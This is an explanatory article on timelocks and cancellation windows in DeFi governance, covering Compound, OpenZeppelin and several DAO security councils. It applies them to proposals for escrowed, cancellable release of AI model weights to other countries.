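# Timelocks with cancellation windows: from decentralized finance to the release of AI model weights

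## Background: queued actions, delays and the right to cancel

A timelock is a program that holds an approved action for a set delay before anyone can carry it out. Timelocks are common in decentralized finance (DeFi), which offers lending, trading and insurance through public programs instead of banks and brokers. When a group votes to change one of these programs or spend its money, the decision goes into a public queue, where anyone can read it for a few days. In many systems, a named person or committee can cancel the decision during this period, called the cancellation window. If nobody cancels it, the decision takes effect without further approval.

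Timelocks with cancellation windows might also help with a problem in AI governance. A company or government that promises another country access to a powerful AI model can later break the promise, and the country has little recourse. If the release were queued in a timelock, the country would receive the model by default, but someone could still cancel the release during the delay if the model proved dangerous.

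### Ledgers, programs and votes

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, with copies held on many computers. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its glossary entry *blockchain* as a distributed ledger of cryptographically signed transactions grouped into blocks. Each block has a cryptographic link to the one before it, so tampering with an old entry can be detected, and an entry becomes harder to alter as more blocks follow it.

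Ethereum, the blockchain that holds the most DeFi money, stores programs, called smart contracts, as well as payments. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which releases a snack when someone inserts the right money and makes the right selection, without a shopkeeper's approval. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out under fixed conditions. By default nobody can delete it, and nobody can reverse a transaction with it. It also has no access to events outside the blockchain unless an outside service supplies the data. A contract can therefore count votes and days, but people have to judge whether a proposal is honest or fraudulent.

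A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members run their common affairs through smart contracts. Members usually hold digital units called governance tokens. IEEE's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* defines these as giving holders the right to propose and vote on decisions. In most DAOs, members with more tokens get more votes. Anyone can buy the tokens on the open market, often anonymously, which is a large part of the security problem described later.

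*What is a DAO?*, another Ethereum page, uses a charity as an example. A few hundred donors in different countries might pay into a common fund and vote on which causes to support. In an ordinary charity, they would rely on a treasurer to carry out the vote, and the treasurer could forget to make the transfer or steal the money. In a DAO, the smart contract holds the fund. When the donors vote to support a flood-relief group, the contract sends the payment without needing a treasurer to approve it.

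In *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance*, Bongaerts, Lambert and colleagues (2025) studied Uniswap, an exchange for swapping digital currencies, between September 2020 and April 2022. A Uniswap proposal went through a forum discussion and two trial votes before the binding vote, which lasted at least seven days and needed a majority and a quorum of 40 million votes. The proposer had to submit audited program code beforehand, so members voted on the exact instructions that would run. If the proposal passed, the code ran automatically after a two-day timelock. One proposal in the sample concerned $20 million for the DeFi Education Fund, to represent Uniswap's interests in Washington. On average, the two largest voters cast 65% of the votes.

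Some groups prefer not to execute votes automatically. They keep their money in a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign. A 4-of-7 multisig needs signatures from four of its seven keys, so the group can lose three keys and still reach its funds, and a thief with three keys can't take them. In some DAOs, the signers are five to twenty trusted members who carry out what the voters decided. In others, votes execute automatically, and the multisig can only cancel the resulting actions.

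### Why a DAO waits after it has already decided

A DAO can change the program that holds its users' money in almost any way, including ways that hurt them. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes the delay as protection for users against the DAO itself, because those who dislike a decision can take their assets out before it runs. For example, someone with savings in a lending program who reads in the queue that the DAO is about to loosen the rules on collateral can withdraw the savings first, without anyone else having to agree with the objection.

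The delay also gives a cancel authority time to stop the action. Projects call this authority a guardian, a vetoer or a security council, and it is typically a multisig. Pahari and colleagues list several reasons to want one. A member may find a bug in the code after the vote has passed. Market conditions may have changed so much since the proposal began that the voters would now decide differently. Or the proposal may be an attack in which someone buys a large block of tokens, uses them to approve a payment to themselves, and then sells them, having risked very little.

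OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, the manual for a ready-made timelock, says that a user who disagrees with a queued operation can exit or try to convince the people with the power to cancel it. Exit protects only users who are paying attention, and only the assets they can withdraw, which excludes the DAO's own treasury. Cancellation also protects inattentive users, but it lets a handful of people overrule the majority. A delay with no cancel authority offers only exit, unless the members can organize a second vote in time.

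### A promise of access to AI

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run and alter the model. The developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own machines and let customers use the models over the internet. Customers have that access only as long as the developer and its government allow it. In June 2026, a US export order cut off users around the world from two Anthropic models.

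Most countries have no good alternative. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and expect a single large training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) describes other countries as having to choose between dependency and weakness. Adopting foreign systems allows the supplier to restrict service or withhold the best capabilities, while limiting their use may leave a state behind economically and militarily.

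Some states may be asked to forgo frontier AI projects and depend on a supplier instead, because fewer projects would mean fewer places for something to go wrong. These states would need something in return. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals in which one inducement for states that are not at the frontier is a share of AI resources and technology. The exchange is unequal because the supplier can withdraw its promise in a day, while a country or company that gives up its own frontier model lets its researchers leave and its hardware age, and could need years to start again.

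Even friendly governments do not fully trust promises of this kind. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000, it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. If the same happens with AI, states that had agreed not to build will start building.

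A recipient that held the weights would not lose the model if a provider cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski call openly released models a hedge "that no producer government can switch off", and advise governments to store the files locally. They add that the files alone are not enough, since the developer of Kimi K3, a large open model from China, recommends 64 or more specialized chips to run it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), whose plan includes a joint AI project among allies, also allows for participants who want the weights themselves rather than only a connection to someone else's servers.

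However, a supplier will seldom want to hand over its best model on the day it finishes training, and a recipient that has stopped building models needs next year's model as well as this year's. Escrow could reconcile these interests. The supplier deposits the weights with a third party, which releases them on a set date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow for a related purpose, in which a country would deposit resources such as computer chips and forfeit them if it broke a pledge of restraint. Here, the deposit would be the weights that the supplier had promised to deliver. If the release is automatic, the supplier cannot back out after making the deposit.

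### No way back

Automatic release is not an easy answer, because nobody can undo a bad one. Once weights are public, anyone can download, study, modify and share them, and no one can recall them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats one asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight models: a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later time but cannot withdraw them once they are public.

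While a model runs on the developer's own machines, its staff can watch for abuse, block a user, repair a fault or withdraw the model. After publication they can do none of this, and a repair reaches only the users who choose to install it. Anyone with the skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered copy with many others. For these reasons, Tse and colleagues want more cautious thresholds for an open release than for a closed one, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release tests for worst-case misuse among its priorities, including deliberately retraining the model for harm.

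None of this makes open release a bad idea in general. Tse and colleagues list large benefits, including outside scrutiny and cheaper research, and observe that the biggest models need so much hardware and expertise that the main concern is misuse by well-resourced actors. Delivering the weights privately to one government would also limit the number of copies, at least until a leak, but the supplier could not recall that copy either.

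DeFi is an imperfect comparison here. A payment that has left a treasury is usually gone, but the loss mostly falls on the people who had money in the system, and the DAO can often repair a bad change to a program with another vote. Most importantly, users can leave the system, whereas nobody can withdraw from a world in which a dangerous model is circulating. The nearest equivalent would be to use the delay to prepare, for instance by repairing software that the model could attack, but Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that frontier models already find such flaws faster than organizations can fix them. A timelock normally allows both exit and cancellation, but for AI weights exit is mostly unavailable, so nearly all the protection has to come from cancellation.

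### What happens if nobody acts

An escrow agreement has to specify what happens on the release date if no one acts. It could require release in all cases, release unless someone cancels it, or release only if someone approves it.

Under a release-regardless policy, the weights go out on the set date, even if someone discovers a serious danger a week before. This is the firmest promise a recipient could get, but it means all the safety has to come from tests before the deposit.

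Releasing the weights only if a board approves protects the world against neglect, because a distracted or deadlocked board releases nothing. It also puts the recipient back roughly where it started, because the board can block release without any grounds, simply by not meeting. Many DAOs already work this way. They vote outside the blockchain and rely on a multisig to carry out the result, and Pahari and colleagues note that the signers can block any proposal by not executing it. Slow approval also does damage. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a model arrives two years late, the recipient could by then have trained a comparable one with about an eighth of the original computing power.

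When a release goes ahead unless cancelled, anyone who wants to stop it has to gather the required signatures before a deadline, and do so visibly. If nobody acts, the recipient gets the model. Some DAOs use a similar default in voting. In nearly all of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, a proposal fails unless enough votes support it. Two of the 48, Lido and Frax, also use "reactive" votes, in which a proposal passes unless enough votes oppose it. Only trusted proposers may start a reactive vote, since otherwise an attacker could keep submitting harmful proposals until the members grew exhausted and missed one. An escrow with the same default would need similar control over which models enter the queue, and how many at a time.

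A default of release unless cancelled can fail in two ways. In a missed cancellation, the authority fails to stop the release of a dangerous model in time. In a wrongful cancellation, it blocks a legitimate release for reasons outside its mandate, such as a trade dispute. Let *p* be the probability that a deposited model is too dangerous to release, *m* the probability that the authority misses a dangerous one, and *w* the probability that it wrongly cancels a safe one. Compared with releasing every model, allowing cancellation reduces the probability of releasing a dangerous model from *p* to *p* × *m*, but also reduces the probability that the recipient of a safe model gets it from 1 to 1 − *w*.

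With invented figures of 10% for *p*, 20% for *m* and 5% for *w*, the risk per model falls from 10% to 2%, and 95% of safe models arrive. Over ten independent releases, however, the chance of at least one dangerous model getting out is about 18%, and the chance that ten safe models all arrive is about 60%. An authority that cancels more readily will lower *m* but probably raise *w*. The recipient may also have trouble telling a justified cancellation from a political one if the evidence of danger is too dangerous to publish.

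DeFi projects have run cancellation windows for years with real money at stake, so their record gives at least some evidence of how those with the power to cancel behave. Can a policy of releasing model weights unless someone cancels be safe enough for the world and still reliable enough for the recipient?

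## What the code of a timelock does

People setting up a DAO can use a ready-made timelock. OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts and publishes free code for them, offers two in its developer guide, *How to set up on-chain governance*. Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, introduced the older one, Timelock, in 2019. OpenZeppelin released its own, TimelockController, in November 2020. The two differ in who may cancel an action and what happens if nobody runs it.

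### Compound's Timelock

Before the Timelock, Compound's administrators could change its lending programs at any moment. The Timelock gives users at least two days to leave before any administrative change. OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the new code, called the old arrangement "instant, forced" and the new one "time-delayed, opt-out". The delay also slows down honest administrators who need to switch off a faulty function, so Compound added a pause guardian, an account that can immediately halt new deposits and loans but cannot stop users from withdrawing or repaying.

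Only the Timelock's administrator account can queue, cancel or execute transactions. At Compound this account is the voting contract, Governor Bravo, so votes decide which commands it sends. The Timelock in turn administers the lending programs. As cursedid0l explains in *compound v2 proposal execution and timelock*, this let Compound replace its first voting contract by changing one entry in the Timelock, without changing the lending programs.

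To queue an action, the administrator supplies five items: the address of the program to call, the amount of ether (Ethereum's currency) to send, the name of the function to run, its inputs, and the earliest time the action may run. *timelock* (2021), a copy of the code posted by ryanmmmmm, first checks that this time is at least the full delay away. It then combines the five items into a hash, marks the hash as queued, and writes the items to the blockchain's public log.

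A hash is a short string of digits computed from a longer piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is impractical. Suppose a DAO votes to pay a software team 50,000 tokens. To execute the payment, the administrator has to supply the five items again, and the program hashes them and looks for the result in its queue. If someone has changed the amount to 500,000, or changed the recipient, the new hash is not in the queue and the payment fails. According to Compound's documentation, a proposal can contain up to ten actions, but no two may be identical. Identical actions would have the same hash, so the Timelock could not tell them apart.

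To cancel, the administrator supplies the same five items and the program removes the mark. The cancel function does not check the time, so the administrator can cancel at any point before execution, even after the delay has ended.

The program makes four checks before it executes an action. The command must come from the administrator, the hash must carry the mark, the earliest time must have arrived, and no more than 14 days may have passed since then. After this 14-day grace period, the program rejects the action as stale. If *q* is the time of queueing, *d* the delay and *e* the earliest time, then *e* ≥ *q* + *d*, and execution at time *t* succeeds only if *e* ≤ *t* ≤ *e* + 14 days. If the call itself fails, perhaps because the treasury is short of funds, Ethereum reverses the whole transaction, including the removal of the mark, so someone can try again before the grace period ends.

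The delay *d* must be between 2 and 30 days, so no vote can cut the notice below two days. The upper limit resulted from the 2019 audit, in which OpenZeppelin warned that a malformed input could set an enormous delay and freeze the contract, since any correction would have to wait out the same delay. This maximum applies only to the compulsory delay. The administrator may choose a later *e*, even a year away, and can cancel the action throughout that time, so the same code could hold an action promised for a distant date, such as the release of a model.

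Only the Timelock itself can change *d*, so a change of delay has to go through the queue like any other action. An attacker who captured the administrator account therefore couldn't immediately shorten the delay to rush through a theft, because the change would first have to wait in public for the full length of the old delay. Actions already in the queue keep their original times.

### Roles and states in OpenZeppelin's TimelockController

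OpenZeppelin divides the administrator's powers among separate roles. A proposer schedules an operation, a canceller can stop it, and an executor runs it after the delay. An admin grants and revokes these roles. A person, a multisig or a voting contract can hold any of them. OpenZeppelin's guide suggests making the voting contract the only proposer and letting anyone execute. Open execution is fairly safe because an executor can run only what a proposer has scheduled. It also prevents anyone from blocking an approved operation by declining to run it.

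An operation is one call or a batch of calls. If any call in a batch fails, none takes effect. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController* tracks each operation with a single number. Zero means the operation is Unset, because nobody has scheduled it or someone has cancelled it. When a proposer schedules it, the program stores the time at which the delay will end. The operation is Waiting until that time and Ready from then on. When someone executes it, the program replaces the time with 1, which means Done, and nobody can schedule or run that operation again.

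In version 4 of OpenZeppelin's code, a canceller can stop an operation until the moment it is executed, even after its timer has run out, because the code counts Ready operations as pending. *Governance*, the manual for that version, could lead a reader to think the right to cancel ends with the timer, because it says that proposers can cancel any pending operation but defines "pending" operations as those whose timer is still running. Cancelling returns an operation to Unset, and a proposer can then schedule it again with a fresh delay, so a canceller who wants to keep blocking it has to cancel it each time.

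The hash works much as it does in Compound's version, except that it leaves out the earliest time. A proposer can also name another operation that has to finish first, and can add an arbitrary number, called a salt, so that a DAO can make the same payment twice without repeating the hash.

A larger difference is that a Ready operation never expires. If nobody runs or cancels it, an executor can still run it years later, when the DAO's reasons for approving it may no longer apply. OpenZeppelin's version for Sui, another blockchain, does have a grace period. According to OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference*, the start and end of the execution period are fixed when the proposer schedules the operation.

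In OpenZeppelin's timelock, as in Compound's, only the timelock itself can change the minimum delay, and the change must first wait out the current delay. But OpenZeppelin's code sets no lower limit, so a DAO can reduce the delay to zero. If the cancellers overlook the operation that does this, a proposer can leave them with no cancellation window for later operations.

### Why cancelling became a separate role

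In early versions of TimelockController, proposers could also cancel operations. OpenZeppelin warned in its manual that a system with several proposers risked a "proposer fight", in which one proposer could cancel any operation, including one to remove it as a proposer.

The arrangement also made it impossible to give a body only the power to cancel. The DAO of Threshold Network wanted a council that could veto dangerous proposals but not make its own. A Threshold developer explained, in a request reproduced in Lightrun's *Add CANCEL_ROLE to TimelockController*, that the only way to let the council cancel was to make it a proposer. A proposer can schedule any call that the timelock is able to make, including a payment of the whole treasury to itself. The developers decided instead to let the council cancel through the voting contract, which was already a proposer.

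OpenZeppelin added the separate canceller role in version 4.6, released in 2022. Its *Release Candidate for Contracts 4.6* presents the role as a response to a potential problem pointed out by Certora, a company that checks smart contracts mathematically. To keep older systems working, the code still makes every initial proposer a canceller, but a DAO can now appoint a council that can only cancel.

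The split limits the damage from stolen keys, because a thief with a canceller's keys can block payments but cannot make one. A bad canceller is still hard to remove, because the order to remove it waits in the same queue, where the canceller can cancel it. Maple Finance's *governor timelock* describes a variant whose cancellers cannot cancel role changes. The 2019 audit found that Compound's pause guardian originally had a similar defect, since a malicious guardian could win a race to keep its own post. Compound fixed this by letting only the administrator appoint the guardian.

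OpenZeppelin calls it very risky to appoint any proposer or canceller besides the voting contract, because an extra proposer can act without a vote and an extra canceller can block what the voters have approved. A security council is one such canceller. A DAO that follows the advice may have little protection after a vote, since in the current edition of OpenZeppelin's *Governance* the member who submitted a proposal can cancel it only before voting starts.

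A cancellation must reach the timelock to stop an operation, no matter who has the power to cancel. CodeHawks' *Canceled proposals are stored in the `TimelockController` as valid proposals* (2025), an audit finding on a system from Regnum Aurum, describes a voting contract that marked a proposal as cancelled but left its operation in the timelock. If anyone can execute operations directly on the timelock, that operation could still run.

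### A proposal from vote to execution

In the following invented example, a member proposes to pay a software team 50,000 tokens. The example uses Compound's settings of two days for review, three days for voting and a two-day delay. The review and voting times are approximate because Compound counts them in blocks.

| Time (UTC), March 2027 | Event | Can someone cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1, 12:00 | A member with more than 25,000 votes submits the proposal | Yes |
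| Wednesday 3, 12:00 | The program records everyone's voting weight, and voting opens | Yes |
| Saturday 6, 12:00 | Voting closes with a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favor | Yes |
| Saturday 6, 18:00 | Someone queues the payment, and the delay begins | Yes |
| Monday 8, 18:00 | The delay ends, and anyone can execute the payment | Yes, until someone executes it |
| Monday 22, 18:00 | The grace period ends, and an unexecuted payment lapses | No longer necessary |

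The delay starts when someone queues the proposal, not when the vote closes. Anyone may queue it, and in this example someone does so six hours after the vote closes. The part of the cancellation window that the code guarantees runs from Saturday evening to Monday evening, so most of it falls on a weekend. Compound's voting contract lets the proposer cancel the proposal, and lets anyone cancel it if the proposer no longer has enough votes to make a proposal.

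To be certain of stopping the payment, the cancellation must be in a block before 18:00 on Monday. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, and the team due to receive the money can time its execute command for the first block after the deadline. A multisig cancellation that gets its last signature at 17:59 may well be too late. If nobody has executed the payment by then, it can still be cancelled on Tuesday or a week later. If both commands land in the same block, the earlier one takes effect.

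A smart contract runs only when someone sends it a transaction, so the payment isn't made at 18:00 on Monday unless somebody calls the execute function then. If nobody does so by 18:00 on March 22, the program rejects every later attempt, and the team needs a new proposal with at least another week of review, voting and delay. With OpenZeppelin's code, the payment would not expire and would stay Ready until someone executed it or a canceller stopped it.

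A release of AI weights that followed this pattern would also need somebody to trigger it. If anyone may execute the release, the recipient can do it, and neither the supplier nor the cancel authority can hold it up by doing nothing. The recipient would still have to act within any grace period.

### What the code guarantees and where it stops

In *Formal Verification of OpenZeppelin* (2022), Certora proved several of these rules for TimelockController. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program obeys a written specification, whereas testing only runs the program on examples. Certora proved that nobody can execute an operation before it is Ready, that a cancelled operation cannot run unless a proposer schedules it again, and that only the timelock can change the delay. The proofs cover only the rules in Certora's specification, and they would miss a fault that appears only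 when a loop runs more than three times, as it does for a batch of four or more calls.

In August 2021, an outside researcher reported a serious flaw in TimelockController, which checked whether a batch was ready only after running it. A batch could therefore cut the delay to zero and schedule itself while running, and whoever ran it could take over the timelock. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* counts 316 deployed copies of the program, including 9 that anyone could have hijacked, though OpenZeppelin found no assets at risk in those. The company's tests had covered every line of the program without revealing the flaw.

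When the code is correct, the delay and the hash together ensure that the timelock does not act early and that it sends exactly the queued instructions to the queued address. They do not ensure that anyone reads those instructions. OpenZeppelin's voting contract saves fees by writing the details of a proposal only to the event log, so a website or monitoring program has to collect them from there. The instructions are in machine-readable form, and the proposal also includes a description in plain language. No program checks that the two match, so a theft described as a routine upgrade passes through the delay in the same way as a real upgrade. OpenZeppelin offers an add-on that lists all scheduled operations, which makes the queue easier to inspect.

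The delay also covers only the powers that a DAO has handed to the timelock. Developers can make their own account an admin when they set up TimelockController, though OpenZeppelin advises them to give up the role afterwards. Developers who keep the admin role cannot shorten the delay, but they can remove cancellers immediately, even during a cancellation window. Certora's *Formal Verification Report for OpenZeppelin Governance Contracts* points out that two DAOs that share a timelock can each use it to change the other's rules, and that a DAO that switches to a new timelock loses access to whatever it had queued in the old one unless it switches back.

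Finally, the hash fixes the address that the timelock will call, but not the program at that address. Many smart contracts pass each call to a second program, which the contract's owners can replace. If they replace it during the delay, the timelock will send the approved instructions to a program that no voter has seen. An attacker exploited a similar gap in 2023 to take over Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the origin of payments. Voters therefore have to check whether the program can change, as well as what it does today. A queue for AI weights would have to record a hash of the weights file. If it recorded only the file's location, the supplier could replace the model with a weaker or more dangerous one after everyone had inspected it.

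## Who may cancel, and how that power is limited

If someone spots a theft or a faulty upgrade in the queue, whether it can be stopped depends on who may cancel, how many of them must agree, what happens if they do nothing, and when their power ends. Five DAOs have settled these points differently. ENS, the Ethereum Name Service, registers readable names such as alice.eth for blockchain addresses. Aave is a lending service, and Shutter develops encryption software for blockchains. The ZKsync network processes transactions outside Ethereum and records the results on it. Lido pools its users' ether and stakes it, which means locking it up to help run Ethereum in return for a reward.

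| Project | Who can intervene | How many must agree | If they do nothing | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | Elected council | 5 of 8 | The action can run after 2 days | July 16, 2028, unless the DAO extends it |
| Aave | Governance guardian | 5 of 9 | The action can run | No published date |
| Shutter (proposed) | Council | 5 of 8 | The action can run after 2 days | No date, but the DAO can vote to remove it |
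| ZKsync (2024 rules) | Council, with guardians as a substitute | 6 of 12, or 5 of 8, to approve | The upgrade lapses after 30 days | Permanent part of the upgrade process |
| Lido | Depositors | 1% of deposits to delay, 10% to block until they have left | The action can run after 4 days | Lasts as long as they hold deposits |

A cancel authority is silent if its members could act but don't, absent if they have lost their keys or stopped answering messages, and captured if an outsider controls it or its members use it for their own ends. During the cancellation window, outsiders may be unable to tell whether an authority is silent or absent.

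### The ENS veto contract

By 2024, the ENS treasury was worth more than the votes needed to seize it. Tokens count in an ENS vote only if their holder has assigned them to a voter beforehand, and most holders had not done this. Alex Van de Sande, a co-founder of ENS, calculated in *[Temp Check] Enable CANCEL role on the DAO* that an attacker could spend about $83 million on tokens and then vote themselves $137 million in assets. As a stopgap, people connected with ENS's developers assigned 3.8 million votes to a contract that could only vote against proposals. An attack became more expensive but remained possible.

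ENS's timelock already held every approved proposal for two days, but only the DAO could order a cancellation. That order needed its own vote and two-day delay, so an attacker would have the money before it took effect. ENS needed a smaller body that could cancel a proposal within the two days.

The ENS timelock follows OpenZeppelin's older rule, so a committee could receive the power to cancel operations only together with the power to schedule them, as at Threshold Network. The ENS delegate alextnetto.eth, in *[EP 5.13] [Executable] Security Council* considered this combination far too broad and proposed giving both powers to a small contract between the committee and the timelock.

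To cancel an operation, the council members sign a command from their multisig to this wrapper contract, which accepts commands only from that multisig. The wrapper passes the cancellation to the timelock, which checks that the wrapper holds the proposer role and deletes the operation. The proposer role also allows scheduling, but the wrapper has no function for it, so the council can only cancel through the wrapper. An escrow for AI weights would need the same separation, because otherwise the keys meant for stopping a release could also start one.

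During the discussion of Van de Sande's proposal, a developer from the software firm ScopeLift raised a possible flaw. If the council cancelled an operation directly in the timelock, the proposal might still count as approved in the voting contract. Anyone could then queue it again, and the council would have to cancel it repeatedly. A reply that traced the code showed that this does not happen, because the voting contract still lists the proposal as queued and so cannot queue it a second time. The attacker would need to win another vote. However, cancellation does not take away the attacker's tokens, so the attacker could try again, and the council would have to be ready to cancel again.

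If the council doesn't act, a malicious proposal runs after two days, as it would have before the council existed. A captured council is worse than none, because whoever controls enough keys can expel the other signers and then cancel every operation, including any that would take away the wrapper's role. The DAO could then neither spend money nor make changes through the timelock. alextnetto.eth accepted this risk because it can be ended after two years, when anyone may call a function that makes the wrapper give up its role.

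The first council needed four of its eight signatures. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, presented this as a compromise between quick coordination and resistance to stolen keys, and asked signers to keep their wallets within reach at all times. According to ENS's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council*, no four signers shared a jurisdiction, so no single government could compel enough of them to sign. For the council that took over in July 2026, ENS raised the threshold to five of eight, so that a cancellation needs a majority. *[Draft] [Social] Proposal for a New Security Council*, which introduced the change, accepts slower emergency action to make it harder for a faction to misuse the veto.

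The people who control a cancel-only wrapper may also hold other powers. The outgoing ENS council had separately received permission to switch off the programs that register names if those programs were compromised. Assessing what a captured council could do therefore requires checking every contract that gives its multisig any power.

### Committees at Aave and Shutter

Aave's Governance Emergency Guardian can cancel a proposal or the package of instructions it would run. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (Dotan, Yaish and colleagues, 2023) reported that six of the Guardian's ten members had to sign. Aave now gives the figure as five of nine. A separate multisig with its own keys handles emergencies in the lending markets and can halt lending with four of seven signatures.

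Dotan and colleagues call such guardians a point of centralization that could be a safeguard or a source of abuse. They cite the theft from Ronin, a bridge for moving money between blockchains, in which the attackers gained control of five of nine keys. Aave's guardian today also requires five keys to act. Unlike the Ronin attackers, however, someone with five of the guardian's keys could obstruct Aave's decisions but not take its funds.

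In 2026, Aave Labs, a company that develops Aave, proposed a new set of signers in *[ARFC] Aave Governance Emergency Guardian*. It wanted to publish their blockchain addresses but not their names, because named signers are easier to deceive, threaten or hack. But anonymity also prevents users from finding out whether five of the nine signers work for the same company. ENS names its council members, and a reviewer of *[Executable] Establishing a new Security Council* asked three of them to link their addresses to their names, so that anyone could check that the elected people held the keys. If a committee could stop one country from receiving an AI model, that country would probably insist on knowing the members' names.

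If Aave's guardian does not act, proposals go ahead, as at ENS. A captured guardian could presumably keep cancelling attempts to replace it, and Aave has published no date on which the guardian's power expires.

When Blockful, the security firm that built the ENS wrapper, examined Shutter's DAO, there was no delay between a proposal passing and running. Anyone with a single token could submit any number of proposals. Tokens worth about $100,000 were enough to reach the quorum, and the treasury held more than $3 million. An attacker could have submitted hundreds of proposals, and the other members would have had to vote down every one to stop the attack.

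Blockful proposed a two-day delay together with a guard, a program that the voting contract calls whenever somebody tries to execute a transaction. The guard computes the transaction's hash and blocks execution if the hash is on a list of vetoed hashes. Five of eight council members can add a hash to the list or remove one added by mistake.

The Shutter council could veto a proposal during the vote, during the delay, or at any later time before execution. The veto would apply to the transaction's hash, so a new proposal containing the same transaction would also fail. An attacker could get around this by changing the amount by one token, which produces a new hash. If an honest proposal and a malicious one contained an identical transaction, vetoing one would block both, so the council would have to search the other active proposals before signing.

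If the council were silent or absent, everything would again go through, and a captured council could veto the transaction that removes the guard. Blockful set no expiry date. It expected the DAO to be able to remove the guard once the DAO's voting rules were safer, which assumes that the council would not veto the removal. The firm also considered having no veto and instead restricting who may submit proposals. Nobody could then block an approved decision, but someone who stole a single proposer's key could put a theft to the vote, and nobody could stop the theft if it passed.

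### ZKsync's reversed default

Even after token holders approve a ZKsync upgrade, it lapses unless the security council or the guardians also approve it, according to OpenZeppelin (2024), which audited the rules. Once someone starts the process on Ethereum, a three-day period for legal objections begins. The guardians are a body of eight that protects the network's stated values, and two of them can extend this period to seven days. The upgrade then waits for up to 30 days. If six of the twelve security council members approve it, it moves on at once. If only the guardians approve it, with five signatures, it moves on when the 30 days end. An approved upgrade waits one more day before anyone can execute it.

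An ordinary upgrade can thus take as little as four days with the council's help, and at least 34 days without it. ZK Nation's *Schedule 4 ZKsync Guardians* lets the guardians step in when the council is "unwilling or unable" to approve an upgrade, for any reason. This partly answers the objection that, if releasing AI weights required approval, a board could block a release simply by not meeting. At ZKsync, an idle council delays an upgrade by about a month. If the guardians are idle too, every upgrade fails, whether legitimate or dangerous, without anyone having signed a refusal.

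A captured council cannot permanently block an upgrade as long as the guardians can gather five signatures. But it can approve a malicious upgrade that has passed the token vote, and the code gives the guardians no way to stop it. They can raise a legal objection off the blockchain, but OpenZeppelin could only assume that the council would respect it by withholding approval. An earlier version of the code gave the guardians a veto, which the developers removed. An emergency upgrade skips the delay if the council, the guardians and the ZK Foundation all sign.

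The audit also found that the guardians' power to cancel certain proposals on ZKsync's own network during voting did not work. Their contract hashed a proposal's description differently from the voting contract, so every cancellation would have referred to a proposal that did not exist, and failed. The developers fixed the fault, which could otherwise have gone unnoticed until the guardians tried to cancel a proposal. OpenZeppelin also found that a captured council could have kept the network frozen by repeating its emergency freeze command, and the developers fixed that too.

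ZKsync Guardians reported that they vetoed nothing in their first year, which they attributed to deterrence and their discussions with proposers. They also found no malicious proposal in that time, so their record provides little evidence of how they would handle one.

Requiring approval makes work for the approvers even when nothing is wrong. A council that only cancels may have nothing to sign for years, while ZKsync's council has to examine every upgrade. Under a 2026 proposal that changed the council's settings, each member receives $3,000 a month. The proposal kept most thresholds at the same percentage of members. A seven-day freeze took nine of twelve members in 2024 and now takes six, according to ZK Nation's *Schedule 3 ZKsync Security Council*. Together, these figures imply a council of eight, four of whom could approve an upgrade.

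### Depositors who can delay a decision at Lido

People who deposit ether with Lido receive a token called stETH, which represents their deposit, but holders of a different token, LDO, vote on how the system runs. A two-day delay on rule changes would be of little use to depositors, because Ethereum limits how quickly staked ether can be withdrawn. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* puts the wait at weeks or months in busy periods, so a hostile majority of LDO holders could change the rules while depositors were still waiting to withdraw.

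Under Dual Governance, which LDO holders approved in 2025, depositors who object to a proposal can lengthen the delay by locking stETH in a contract. If they lock less than 1% of all stETH, an approved proposal can run after four days. Lido's *Dual Governance*, an analysis of the settings, shows that depositors have only the first three days to object. The fourth gives a temporary emergency committee time to react.

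At 1%, the proposal stops and a new delay of at least five days begins. The delay grows in proportion to the opposition, up to 45 days at 10%. If *R* is the percentage of stETH locked, between 1 and 10, the delay in days is

*T* = 5 + 40 × (*R* − 1) / 9.

Opposition of 5.5% therefore delays the proposal by 25 days. During that time, LDO holders can cancel it, and depositors can take their tokens back once they have been locked for five hours.

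If at least 10% is still locked after 45 days, a "rage quit" begins. The opponents' deposits leave Lido, and no proposal can run until they are out. If the opposition stays below 10%, the system enters a closing phase of up to three days, then a five-hour period in which pending proposals can run even if objections continue. An opposition of 9% would therefore delay proposals by about six weeks but not block them. Runtime Verification, which reviewed the design, proved that the objection phase has a maximum length if no rage quit occurs. With Lido's settings, the maximum is about 48 days, provided that someone triggers each phase change promptly.

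The depositors never cancel anything. LDO holders who refuse to back down can still carry out their plan after a rage quit, and it will then affect only the people who stayed. The design is a poor fit for AI weights because the people threatened by a dangerous model have nowhere to withdraw to. The sliding delay could still be useful. It would let a few worried reviewers hold up a release for a few weeks of further tests, and only a larger group could hold it up for longer.

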